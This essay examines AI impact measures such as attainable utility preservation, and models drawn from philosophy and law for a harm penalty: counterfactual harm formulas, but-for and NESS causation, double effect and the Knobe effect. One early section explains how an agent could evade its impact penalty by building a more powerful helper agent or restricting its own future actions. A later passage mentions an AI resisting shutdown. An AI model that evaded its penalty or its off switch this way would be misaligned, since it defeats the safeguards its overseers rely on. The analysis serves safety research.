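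Turner answered that a good measure would limit how far each agent could push the world in any direction, and that the combined effects of several agents should not exceed the sum of their limits. That would slow the agents down, but a thousand of them pushing the same way can still gain enough power for a catastrophe if each is allowed a thousandth of it. Somebody would have to set a combined limit and divide it among the agents' owners, which is a political decision about who may change the world and how much.

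People may also give up control voluntarily. If a city lets an AI run its traffic lights, then its hospitals and then its budget, each step may seem sensible and bring only a small penalty. Whether the city has lost something important or just saved itself work depends on how much its residents value running things themselves.

### Agents that build other agents

AUP measures what one agent can attain. Armstrong pointed out that an agent might therefore avoid the penalty by building a second, more powerful agent to do its work. The second agent could restrain the first just enough to keep the first agent's measured abilities where they would have been if it had done nothing. In a version by a commenter on TurnTrout's 2018 post, the new agent pursues the first one's real goal but would switch to an auxiliary goal if asked. The first agent's attainable utility under the auxiliary goal then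 stays high, even though an unrestrained agent is now acting in the world.

Turner hoped that penalising the agent for becoming more able to earn its own task reward would prevent this, because a helper that blocked those gains would also make the agent worse at its task. But a reader called Ofer pointed out another way around the penalty, which exploits the comparison with doing nothing. Armstrong worked through an example and concluded that AUP can fail whenever an agent can restrict its own future actions. Turner basically agreed and thought a better design might solve the problem, but he didn't have one.

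This weakness matters more for catastrophes than for vases. A cleaning robot is unlikely to build a second robot to hide a broken vase from its own penalty, but the catastrophe-only position concerns agents capable of something similar. More information about human values wouldn't necessarily fix the weakness either. If the penalty tracked the widow's bath water but covered only the first agent's actions, a second agent could still spill it.

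### Where to put the limit

Shah demanded that an impact measure, on its own, rule out every way of causing human extinction while still letting AI do most of what people already used it for in 2018. Turner replied to Shah's AlphaGo example that people can recover from losing at Go.

Shah asked whether a low-impact agent could break a vase, given that people can buy another. Turner said it could if its task was to break vases, but if its task was something else, even a slight penalty would make it go around the vase. What a block on catastrophes rules out therefore depends on what people can replace.

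Turner proposed finding the right λ by starting high and lowering it slowly. This works if every catastrophic plan requires much more power than the reasonable plans do, for instance ten times as much. Suppose no plan earns a task reward above 1, and each unit of power gained costs λ:

| Plan | Task reward | Power gained | Worthwhile when λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a few paperclips | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
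| Take over the world | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Cure a major disease | 1 | 30 | 0.033 |

Designers who start λ at 1 and keep halving it will find the paperclip plan at 0.125, well before λ is low enough for the AI to take over the world. But they can't get the cure this way, because λ would reach the takeover point before it was low enough for the AI to attempt the cure.

The figures are invented, but large tasks plausibly require a lot of power. To cure a disease, an AI may need laboratories, money, staff and deep knowledge of biology, all of which would help it do many other things. When a reader asked whether an AI designing solar cells could read a materials science textbook, Turner said the answer depended on how much power the AI would gain by reading it, compared with other plans.

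Shah thought the idea was unclear. Turner had compared the agent to a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will be fired for increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours or find a better source of steel. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Krakovna feared that an agent with this penalty would either do nothing or simply maximise its task reward, depending on λ. She suggested testing whether it could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.

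Turner acknowledged that AUP holds back good agents as much as bad ones, and that nobody could ask such an agent to make the future safe single-handedly. He suspected, with low confidence, that designers can have only two of three things: large effects, no fixed description of the world, and few or no assumptions about values. AUP gives up large effects. Turner thought another design might achieve large benefits and avoid catastrophe without assuming much about human preferences, but it would need to start with a description of the world. The vase and mug examples showed that such a description can itself contain value judgements.

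Preventing an AI from having large effects also prevents large benefits. If an AI could have cured a disease that kills a million people a year, a million people die for each year that caution delays the cure. Accepting those deaths may be justified if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction, but that is a judgement about how to weigh deaths that AI could prevent against deaths it might cause. Developers may also go ahead before that judgement is settled. Turner expected competition to tempt them to cut corners, and noted that a single developer who allows too much impact, or drops the penalty altogether, could undo everyone else's restraint.

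### Limiting an AI's power, or protecting people's

More recent proposals combine a limit on impact with other safeguards, or measure human power directly. In Nayebi's design, the AUP term ranks fourth of five components, just above the task. The agent asks for approval before it acts, and any agent it creates must have the same five components, which would rule out an unrestrained helper. Nayebi proves that, under certain assumptions, the design keeps the agent open to correction. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one altered by an attacker, will ever break the rules.

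The design avoids a full account of human values by relying on an overseer. Nayebi shows that an agent can be fully open to correction and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a net benefit, he assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average. The second assumption is reasonable for a chatbot but not for an AI that runs a ventilator. The overseer's values also take the place of everyone else's, so the designers have to decide who controls the off switch.

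Designers must also choose the auxiliary rewards. Nayebi's proofs don't depend on any particular set, so they can't show that the AUP term protects what people care about. Because this term takes priority over the task, the agent isn't allowed to accept more impact in order to be more useful. It will refuse to make an omelette if one of the auxiliary rewards depends on eggs staying whole, and the term gives it no reason to spare vases if none of the rewards depends on them.

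*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, starts from people's abilities instead of the agent's. The robot has no task reward. It considers many goals each person might have, estimates how well that person could achieve them, and combines these estimates into a single score for human power, which it tries to increase. This addresses the case of the household robot that locks a resident out and keeps a key, because the score falls when the resident can do less.

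To calculate the score, designers have to specify which goals people might have, and assume how rational those people are and what they expect others to do. They also have to decide how to combine different people's power. Suppose one resident can achieve 8 of 10 possible goals and another only 2. The robot can either raise the first resident to 10 or raise the second to 3. If the designers add the two numbers, helping the first resident scores higher, 12 to 11. If they multiply them, helping the second scores higher, 24 to 20. Neither formula uses information about what the residents want, but choosing one means taking a position on fairness.

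*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes these choices explicit. It combines a person's ability to achieve each possible goal into a measure of that person's power, then combines power across people, time and possible futures. Someone has to decide at each stage how much a gain for one goal, person or year can make up for a loss elsewhere. A robot with this objective also has reason to change the world a great deal if that would give people more power, so it is no longer a low-impact agent. It would protect the widow's bath water only if the designers had included keeping it among the goals she might have.

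## Harm and causation as models for an impact measure

A measure that scores only the amount of change gives a kilogram of oxygen the same score as a kilogram of poison, and an AI that diverts a hurricane away from a city the same score as one that sends a hurricane there. Most people would say that only the poison and the hurricane sent to the city do harm. Unlike such a measure, the ordinary idea of harm includes somebody whom the change affects and a judgement that it leaves that person worse off. Philosophers and courts have long tried to work out when one person harms another, and since 2022 AI researchers have turned some of their ideas into formulas.

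### Worse off than they would otherwise have been

According to the *counterfactual comparative account*, an act harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition of harm. A burglar who steals a bicycle harms its owner, who would otherwise still have it.

A rival account compares the person's situation with how it was before. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call this the historical model and the other account the counterfactual model. The two differ in the same way as the starting-state and inaction baselines. Suppose a clerk loses a cheque that was on its way to a pensioner. The pensioner is no poorer than she was yesterday, so under the historical model she has not been harmed, but under the counterfactual model she has, because she would have the money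 if the clerk had not made the mistake.

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley raised two objections to the counterfactual account. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends the account against both. In Bradley's first example, Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him.

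Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin slightly. The Joker seems to harm Robin by depriving him of a present, and he does this only by getting Batman to change his mind. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so if the Joker harms Robin, Batman does too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful if they also think it is wrong.

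In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, Feinberg (1986) suggests asking whether the victim is worse off than if the other person had acted as he should have. By this test, Batman did no harm because he didn't owe Robin any golf clubs, but a shop assistant who refuses to hand over clubs that a customer has paid for does harm. These answers are sensible, but designers who used this comparison as a baseline would have to tell the agent what it ought to do. Krakovna wanted baselines to represent what happens by default so that designers wouldn't have to specify this.

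Bradley's other objection concerns *pre-emption*, where one cause produces a result that another was about to produce anyway. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and the account implies that it didn't harm him. Feinberg gives a more realistic case, in which a boy falling from a cliff to certain death touches a live wire that an electric company has negligently left uninsulated. Feinberg thinks the company harmed the boy but deprived him of only about a second of life. In a similar case in 1932, an American court called the lost life "too short to be given pecuniary allowance".

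An inaction baseline has the same fault. A robot could smash a vase without penalty if somebody else was just about to knock it over. Likewise, the car on the winding road incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee, because a crash would have spilled it anyway.

Philosophers still disagree about how to handle such cases. Hanna's defence relies on distinguishing overall harm from harm in a particular respect. A later paper, also called *Harm*, argues that his defence fails and that Bradley's two objections have the same root cause. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme proposes revising the account so that only some of the possible acts in a situation count as relevant alternatives. Bradley would give up the concept of harm. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* quotes him as saying that it deserves to "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed burning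 things released.

Designers don't need to settle what "harm" means. Giving Batman a tiny penalty for keeping his golf clubs makes little practical difference. Pre-emption is a more serious problem, because it would let an agent do anything somebody else was about to do.

The counterfactual account also has trouble with people who are already badly off. Suppose a tenant has lived without heating for years, and an AI that takes over the building changes nothing. The tenant is no worse off than before, or than if the AI had been idle. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh argues that a harm can be either a loss of well-being or the presence of ill-being, so the tenant's suffering would still count as a harm. But Unruh distinguishes harm from harming, so it doesn't follow that the AI harmed the tenant.

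Sometimes there is nothing to compare with. Feinberg discusses a 1980 California lawsuit over a girl who lived only four years because of a hereditary disease. One argument was that a laboratory's negligent test had deprived her of the other 72.6 years of a normal life. But if the laboratory had done the test properly, her parents would not have conceived her, so she would not have had those years either.

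### How courts decide what caused a loss

Before a court can make someone pay for a loss, it has to decide whether that person caused it. Courts usually start with the *but-for test*, under which an act caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. An inaction baseline makes the same comparison.

In the standard counterexample to the but-for test, two people carelessly start separate fires that meet and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so the test implies that neither person caused the loss. The same could happen with two AI-run chemical plants on one river. If each releases enough waste to kill all the fish, neither incurs a penalty for the dead fish under an inaction baseline.

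In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An act counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without the act. For the first plant, the set could contain its own waste, the river's flow and the lack of a filter, but not the second plant's waste. These conditions are enough to kill the fish, but not without the first plant's waste. The first plant therefore caused the deaths, and by the same reasoning so did the second.

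The test also works for the spilled coffee. The car's sudden turn and the open cup were together enough to spill it, but the open cup alone wasn't. The crash that would have spilled it never happened, so it isn't one of the actual conditions, and the turn still counts as a cause.

However, the NESS test finds far too many causes. Under the test, the bank that lent the money for the plant and the plant manager's parents also contributed to the deaths of the fish. Courts therefore add a requirement of *proximate cause*, which limits responsibility to results closely enough connected to the act. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship's crew let oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire during welding work and damaged a wharf. The court held that the company that had chartered the ship was not liable for the fire, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the oil would burn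 on water. Courts may also decide that another person's free and deliberate act breaks the causal chain between the original act and the result.

Impact measures also need some limit on remote effects, but the limit they use usually depends on time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an effect that begins 1,000 steps later counts less than 0.01% as much as an immediate one. An agent could therefore avoid almost all of the penalty by using a slow poison, whereas a court would hold a human poisoner responsible however long the poison took. If an AI cures a patient who commits a robbery the next day, the robbery counts almost in full against the AI, though a court would attribute it to the patient.

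Proximate cause would therefore help with Filan's worry about an AI that cures cancer and becomes responsible for everything the survivors do. But there is no formula for it. Judges consider what people could have foreseen, what the legal rule was meant to prevent and what seems fair, and all three involve values. The but-for and NESS tests need fewer value judgements, but they can't distinguish harm from benefit. A plant that feeds the fish passes both tests as a cause of their survival.

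### A formula based on a default action

Richens and colleagues combine a causal comparison with a utility function *U*, which represents how good each outcome is for the person affected. They compare what the agent did with a *default action*, such as giving a patient no treatment. If the actual outcome is *y*, the harm is

*h* = Σ P(*y*\* | what happened) · max(*U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*), 0)

The formula sums over every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have led to on the same occasion. It counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default, much as relative reachability counts only lost options. Cases in which the person would have been worse off are classed as benefits. The agent then maximises *U* − λ*h*, which has the same form as a task reward with an impact penalty.

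Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors who would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths among patients who would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

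If *U* is 1 for survival and 0 for death, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and Treatment 2 an expected harm of 0.1. Both have the same survival rate, so an agent that considers only survival rates has no reason to prefer either. An agent that also counts expected harm, with any λ above 0, prefers Treatment 1, as doctors do. Comparing overall probabilities failed in the same way in the example of the visitor who might knock over a vase.

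Here λ is also easier to interpret than in most impact measures, because *h* and *U* have the same units. An agent with a λ of 9 accepts one unit of harm only in return for at least ten units of benefit.

In one experiment, Richens and colleagues used a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trials. The dose with the greatest expected effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With a λ of 100, the agent chose 17.3 milligrams. Accepting an effect 2% below the maximum reduced the expected harm by 90%.

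Another example shows how the formula can prevent interference. Alice has made an investment with an expected return of $100, though the actual return could be much higher or lower. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return $80 to her. An assistant that only dislikes risk never makes the trade. If it dislikes risk enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that uses the harm formula, with leaving the investment alone as the default, makes the trade if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so its behavior still depends heavily on the choice of λ.

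Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any objective based only on actions and actual outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have done at least as much good with less harm. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is.

### What the formula leaves open

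To calculate *h*, an agent needs to know what would have happened to the same patient without treatment, which nobody can observe. The figure of 0.1 assumes that patients who are allergic to Treatment 2 are as likely as others to survive untreated. If all of them would have died anyway, the harm is 0, and if all of them would have lived, it is 0.2. A trial would give the same survival rates in all three cases. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a related definition to software that helps experts make predictions, where harm occurs only if the expert would have been right without help. Under certain assumptions, data can at least put bounds on the average harm from such software.

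Somebody also has to choose the default action. Suppose medical guidelines call for Treatment 1, but a doctor gives no treatment and the patient dies. The doctor did no harm if the default is no treatment, but the expected harm is above zero if the default is Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues think no treatment is the right default for a bystander with no duty to the patient. They offer no general method for choosing a default and treat it as part of the question the user of the formula wants to answer.

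To handle pre-emption, they let the user ignore some of the routes by which an act affects the outcome. Suppose Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have robbed him. To find the harm that Alice did directly, the user imagines that Alice didn't rob Bob but keeps Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Since Eve didn't rob Bob, he would have kept his property, so Alice harmed him.

But ignoring Eve isn't always right. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing his only $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Richens and colleagues think Alice harmed Bob, in the relevant sense, only in the first case. Yet the two cases have the same causal structure and the same utilities, with 2 for the best outcome, 1 for what Alice brings about and 0 for what Eve would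 have done. The user has to ignore Eve in the first case and include her in the second to get the intended answers. So even a complete causal model and a utility function don't determine which comparison to use.

### A default level of well-being

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a *default utility* instead of a default action. The default utility, *d*, is a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if it leaves them below *d* and taking it, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

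Their test of causation improves on the but-for test by letting us hold some actual facts fixed. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if *d* is the utility of being alive.

The default utility also separates harm from failing to benefit. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so *d* is his well-being without them, and Batman doesn't harm him by keeping them. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, *d* would be higher and Batman would harm him by keeping the clubs. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage.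 It also makes the measure depend on local customs.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into a number. If the actual outcome has utility *u* and an alternative would have caused an outcome with a higher utility *u*′, the harm is

min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*

or 0 if this is negative. When there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the largest number. Suppose the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20, which has a utility of 0.2, but Alice has only $5 with her. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, she does no harm, because she couldn't have done better.

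For the two medical treatments, they set *d* to the utility of being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died untreated. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. Richens and colleagues had found that Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and Treatment 1 harms none.

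Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. An agent that cares enough about avoiding harm would then prefer no treatment to Treatment 2. If Treatment 2 is the only one available, giving it is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and withholding it is worth 0.5, so the agent withholds it when λ is above 3. With a λ of 10, it would let 50 out of 100 patients die instead of 20.

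Richens and colleagues reply that the other definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The improved but-for test lets us hold fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot. The soldier would then have survived a rescue attempt, so under this test the officer harmed him by staying on the bank, even though he would have died either way.

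The result also depends on which alternatives the designers list. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, while its human driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him. If Bob's utility is 1 unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car, and *d* is 1, the car harms him. But Beckers and colleagues don't call this "strict" harm if the car's only alternative was to do nothing, because Bob would then have been worse off. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had warned him. If he is right, and the designers list a warning as an alternative, the car strictly harmed him.

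### Whether harm can ever be specified completely

Both definitions require users to supply the utilities and the default. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that nobody can ever completely specify harm.

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let *O* be the correct classification of situations as harmful or harmless. Its entropy, H(*O*), measures how uncertain someone without a specification would be about the right answer. If half of all situations are harmful, H(*O*) is one bit. The mutual information, I(*O*; *I*), is how much of this uncertainty the specification *I* removes. Young's theorem states that whenever the correct classification is external to the specification,

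I(*O*; *I*) < H(*O*)

so some uncertainty always remains.

Young's proof sketch has two steps. The first is that *O* contains information the specification lacks, because *O* is external to it. The second is that a perfect specification would lack nothing, which contradicts the first. But the first step assumes the conclusion. Something can be external to a specification and still be fully described by it. Suppose the owner of a house decides which of 64 floor tiles a robot must not step on, and the designers copy the list into the robot's program. The owner's decision is external to the program, yet the program classifies every tile correctly. Young compares specifications with maps, which can't contain everything about a territory. But a map can still be complete in a particular respect, such as showing every town on the coast.

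Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about external reference that others could challenge. The medical triage example is more convincing. An AI has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. It could minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any one person, and "minimise harm" doesn't specify which. Even perfect predictions of what will happen to each patient wouldn't settle the choice. If people disagree about the right answer, anyone who writes a specification has to take a side, as designers do when they choose a default utility.

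Even a valid proof would barely weaken the case for impact measures, because it would rule out only perfect specifications. A measure that recognised 99% of serious harms could still be very useful. Young recommends building systems that operate safely despite incomplete specifications, which is what an impact penalty is meant to achieve.

### What designers would have to know

A harm formula can solve problems that no choice of λ could solve when the penalty depended only on the amount of change. Suppose each of the chemical plant's two reactions earns a reward of 100 a day, and the poison lowers nearby people's well-being by a total of 30 while the oxygen doesn't affect them. The AI's net reward is 100 − 30λ for the poison and 100 for the oxygen, so it chooses the oxygen at any λ above 0. A robot that kicks over the bath water would receive a large penalty if it belongs to the widow who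 treasures it and none if it belongs to the widow who wants to be rid of it. The household robot that locks a resident out and keeps a key would also receive a penalty, because the penalty depends on the resident's situation instead of the robot's.

All of these results come from the utility function. If the designers had a complete one, they could use it as the task reward, and the robot would avoid the vase without an impact penalty. The harm term would still make a difference when helping one person means hurting another. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, five hospital patients will die without organ transplants, and a healthy man called Billy is walking past. Maximising total utility favours killing Billy for his organs. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him. Leaving him alone harms nobody, because the five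 deaths add nothing to the harm term under that default. The designers therefore have to decide how much weight to give the term.

A less complete utility function might be enough for some purposes. The designers could record only whether each person is dead, injured or well, which takes far less information than a full account of what people want. They would still have to choose a default and decide whose well-being to include, for example whether to count animals or people not yet born. The measure would then distinguish the poison from the oxygen, but it would not penalize spilling the widow's bath water.

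## Double effect, foresight and reasonable care as models for an impact measure

A harm formula requires information about how well off each person is. The doctrine of double effect, an old idea in ethics, seems to require less. It distinguishes harm that people aim at from harm they only foresee, and the difference depends on how a plan works, not on how bad its results are. An AI that could make this distinction by examining its own plans might avoid some terrible actions without a utility function for the people around it.

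The best-known version is the *doctrine of double effect*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that people may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as they don't intend the death. In a 1949 formulation by Joseph Mangan, a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

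- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The reason for allowing the bad effect is serious enough in proportion to it.

Suppose a pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill 20 people who live next door. If the war is just, destroying an enemy factory is acceptable in itself. The pilot wants to destroy the factory and would be glad if the neighbours were away. Their deaths don't help stop shell production. Under the doctrine of double effect, the pilot may drop the bombs if losing the factory shortens the war enough to outweigh 20 deaths. A second pilot bombs a housing estate and kills 20 people to frighten the enemy into surrender. The doctrine forbids this, even though the death toll is the same and the war may end just as soon,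 because the second pilot's plan depends on the deaths.

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer away from five workmen onto a track with one. The doctrine permits this because steering is harmless in itself, the driver aims only to miss the five, the one man's death doesn't help to save them, and five lives outweigh one. Foot notes that if the man survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver wouldn't jump out and kill him with a crowbar. The doctrine forbids pushing a bystander in front of the tram to stop it, because his body would be the means of saving the five.

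Most people's judgements fit this pattern. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) found that 71% of 6,842 participants thought it permissible to divert a train towards one person, while 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of it. The figures in the original study were 89% and 11%. That study also included two scenarios in which the side track loops back towards the five people. Diverting the train was approved by 56% of participants when the body of a man on the loop would stop it, and by 72% when a heavy object behind him would. This gap is much smaller, so most of the difference between diverting and pushing probably comes from something other than whether the death is a means of saving the five.

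Foot also came to prefer another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver has to injure either five people or one, whereas somebody who kills a patient for his organs injures one person in order to help others. Her explanation resembles the rule behind the inaction baseline, that an agent is responsible for what it does and not for what it allows.

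### Where the doctrine needs values

The condition that the act is acceptable in itself requires somebody to list the acts that aren't, and the condition about proportion requires somebody to compare 20 deaths with a shorter war. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think that the principles people use for such comparisons alone determine which acts are permissible. A doctor may give a dying patient strong painkillers even if they might shorten the patient's life, but may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor needn't intend death in either case, and the cases differ only in the balance of good and harm.

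The conditions about intention and means look more promising for a value-agnostic measure. Whether the second pilot needs the deaths depends on how the bombing is supposed to bring about a surrender, and someone could work that out without knowing that death is bad.

But these conditions give the wrong answers for the vase and the omelette. The robot doesn't need the vase to break to reach B, so that breakage is a side effect. It does need the eggs to break to make an omelette, so that breakage is a means. If the designers counted both as harms, a ban on harmful means would stop the robot from cooking but let it walk through the vase. To reverse these results, they have to decide that a broken egg isn't a harm and that saving two steps doesn't justify losing a vase. Some versions of the doctrine also require people to avoid a bad effect if they can get the good one without it. That would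 send the robot round the vase, but also round every patch of dust, unless somebody had specified which effects were bad.

The test is more useful for harm that an agent causes on purpose. A paperclip-making AI that stops people from switching it off does so as a means of making more paperclips. A program that examined the AI's plan could find this out without knowing why people care about the switch. But it would also report that the cook intends to break eggs, and somebody would have to say which intention matters.

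### How finely to describe an intention

Even this limited use requires a definite way to tell what an agent intends. In another of Foot's cases, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the people trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. They might argue that they don't intend to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot calls this argument ridiculous, but asks how close an effect has to be to what people aim at before it counts as part of their aim. Philosophers call this the *closeness problem*.

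The pilot who bombs the housing estate could make a similar excuse. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, report Jonathan Bennett's argument that such a bomber only needs the residents to *seem* dead until the war ends, so the plan would work just as well if they then came back to life.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its purpose, and whether they come to harm as a result. The bomber involves the residents by bombing them, so it doesn't matter whether she needs them dead. Fischer and colleagues object with the case of Jack, who wants Sam out of the library so he can ask Mary for a date. Jack makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse, Sam drives there, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack involved Sam in something to further his own purpose, and Sam died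 as a result, but Jack didn't aim at any serious harm.

Replying that Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose and the drive killed him would also excuse the bomber, because the residents' *seeming* dead served the bomber's purpose and the bombs killed them. Quinn's version also depends on values, because it applies only when the agent violates somebody's moral rights. Without that restriction, it would condemn a commander who sends soldiers into battle in a justified war.

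Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, argues that critics have exaggerated it and that the doctrine needs no rule about closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the problem, a dilemma combining two earlier versions, remains unsolved.

### The chairman and the environment

If designers counted an effect as intentional whenever most people would call it that, they still wouldn't keep values out, as *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) shows. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible.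 The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

In the first version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In the second, 77% said that he did *not* help it intentionally, although he cared just as little. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

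The result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two successful ones, including one by Klein and colleagues with a somewhat larger effect than the original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found that 90.5% called the harm intentional, while only 7.5% called the help intentional. At least one study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), didn't find the pattern in any of the 16 scenarios it tested on 416 Iranian students, though only 26 students read each scenario.

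Why people answer this way is less clear. Knobe suggests that people call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones because they are quicker to blame than to praise. On one reading, morality is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman think instead that people avoid saying "he didn't do it intentionally" because it would sound like an excuse. If so, we would expect people who can blame the chairman in some other way to stop calling the harm intentional.

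Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, tested Adams and Steadman's explanation by asking 67 people to rank four statements about the chairman. About 52% ranked first the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and deserved blame. Only 21% ranked first the statement that he did not harm it intentionally but still deserved blame, which is the answer to be expected if Adams and Steadman are right. Frank Hindriks offers a third explanation, that the difference depends on what the chairman took to be a reason against the programme rather than on the moral value of the result. Cova's *New experimental challenges to Hindriks* disputes this. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found a weaker effect among first-generation immigrants and a stronger one among managers, and doubt that any single explanation fits everyone.

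The explanations have much the same consequence for a designer. A program that learns from people's answers which effects are intentional will partly learn which effects they consider bad or blameworthy, or which ones they expect others to avoid.

### Computing what an agent intends

A formal definition could be more neutral than ordinary speech. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote most of the doctrine in a logic that a computer can reason with. To test whether a harm is a means, their program deletes all facts about the people or objects involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Switching the trolley still saves the others if the man on the side track is deleted, so his death is a side effect. But without the man on the footbridge, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means. The program correctly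 allowed the switch and rejected the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their definition of a means is far from perfect, and they left out a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all.

The experimenters supplied the values. The program needs a list of forbidden acts, a utility for every effect and a threshold that the net benefit must exceed. In the simulation, each death counted as −1 and the threshold was 0.5, so the net benefit of saving two people exceeded the threshold even if one other person died. The program also needs the agent's intentions. It derived these from an obligation to save the two people, which the experimenters had written in.

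Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that nobody can infer intentions from behaviour or utilities alone. If two self-driving cars each hit a dog to avoid a person, and one has learned to like killing dogs, only the other complies with the doctrine of double effect. They conclude that nobody can verify a system that reveals only its actions. Asking it what it intends would mean trusting it to answer honestly.

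*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) derives an agent's intentions from its beliefs and its own utility function. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been certain anyway. Suppose an agent can pull a lever that saves five people but kills one man. Each death counts as −1 and pulling the lever counts as −0.1, so pulling it is worth −1.1. If the five were going to survive anyway, leaving the lever alone would be worth 0, so the agent wouldn't pull it. It therefore intends to save them. If the one man were going to die anyway, leaving the lever alone would be worth −6, so the agent would still pull it, which means it doesn't intend his death.

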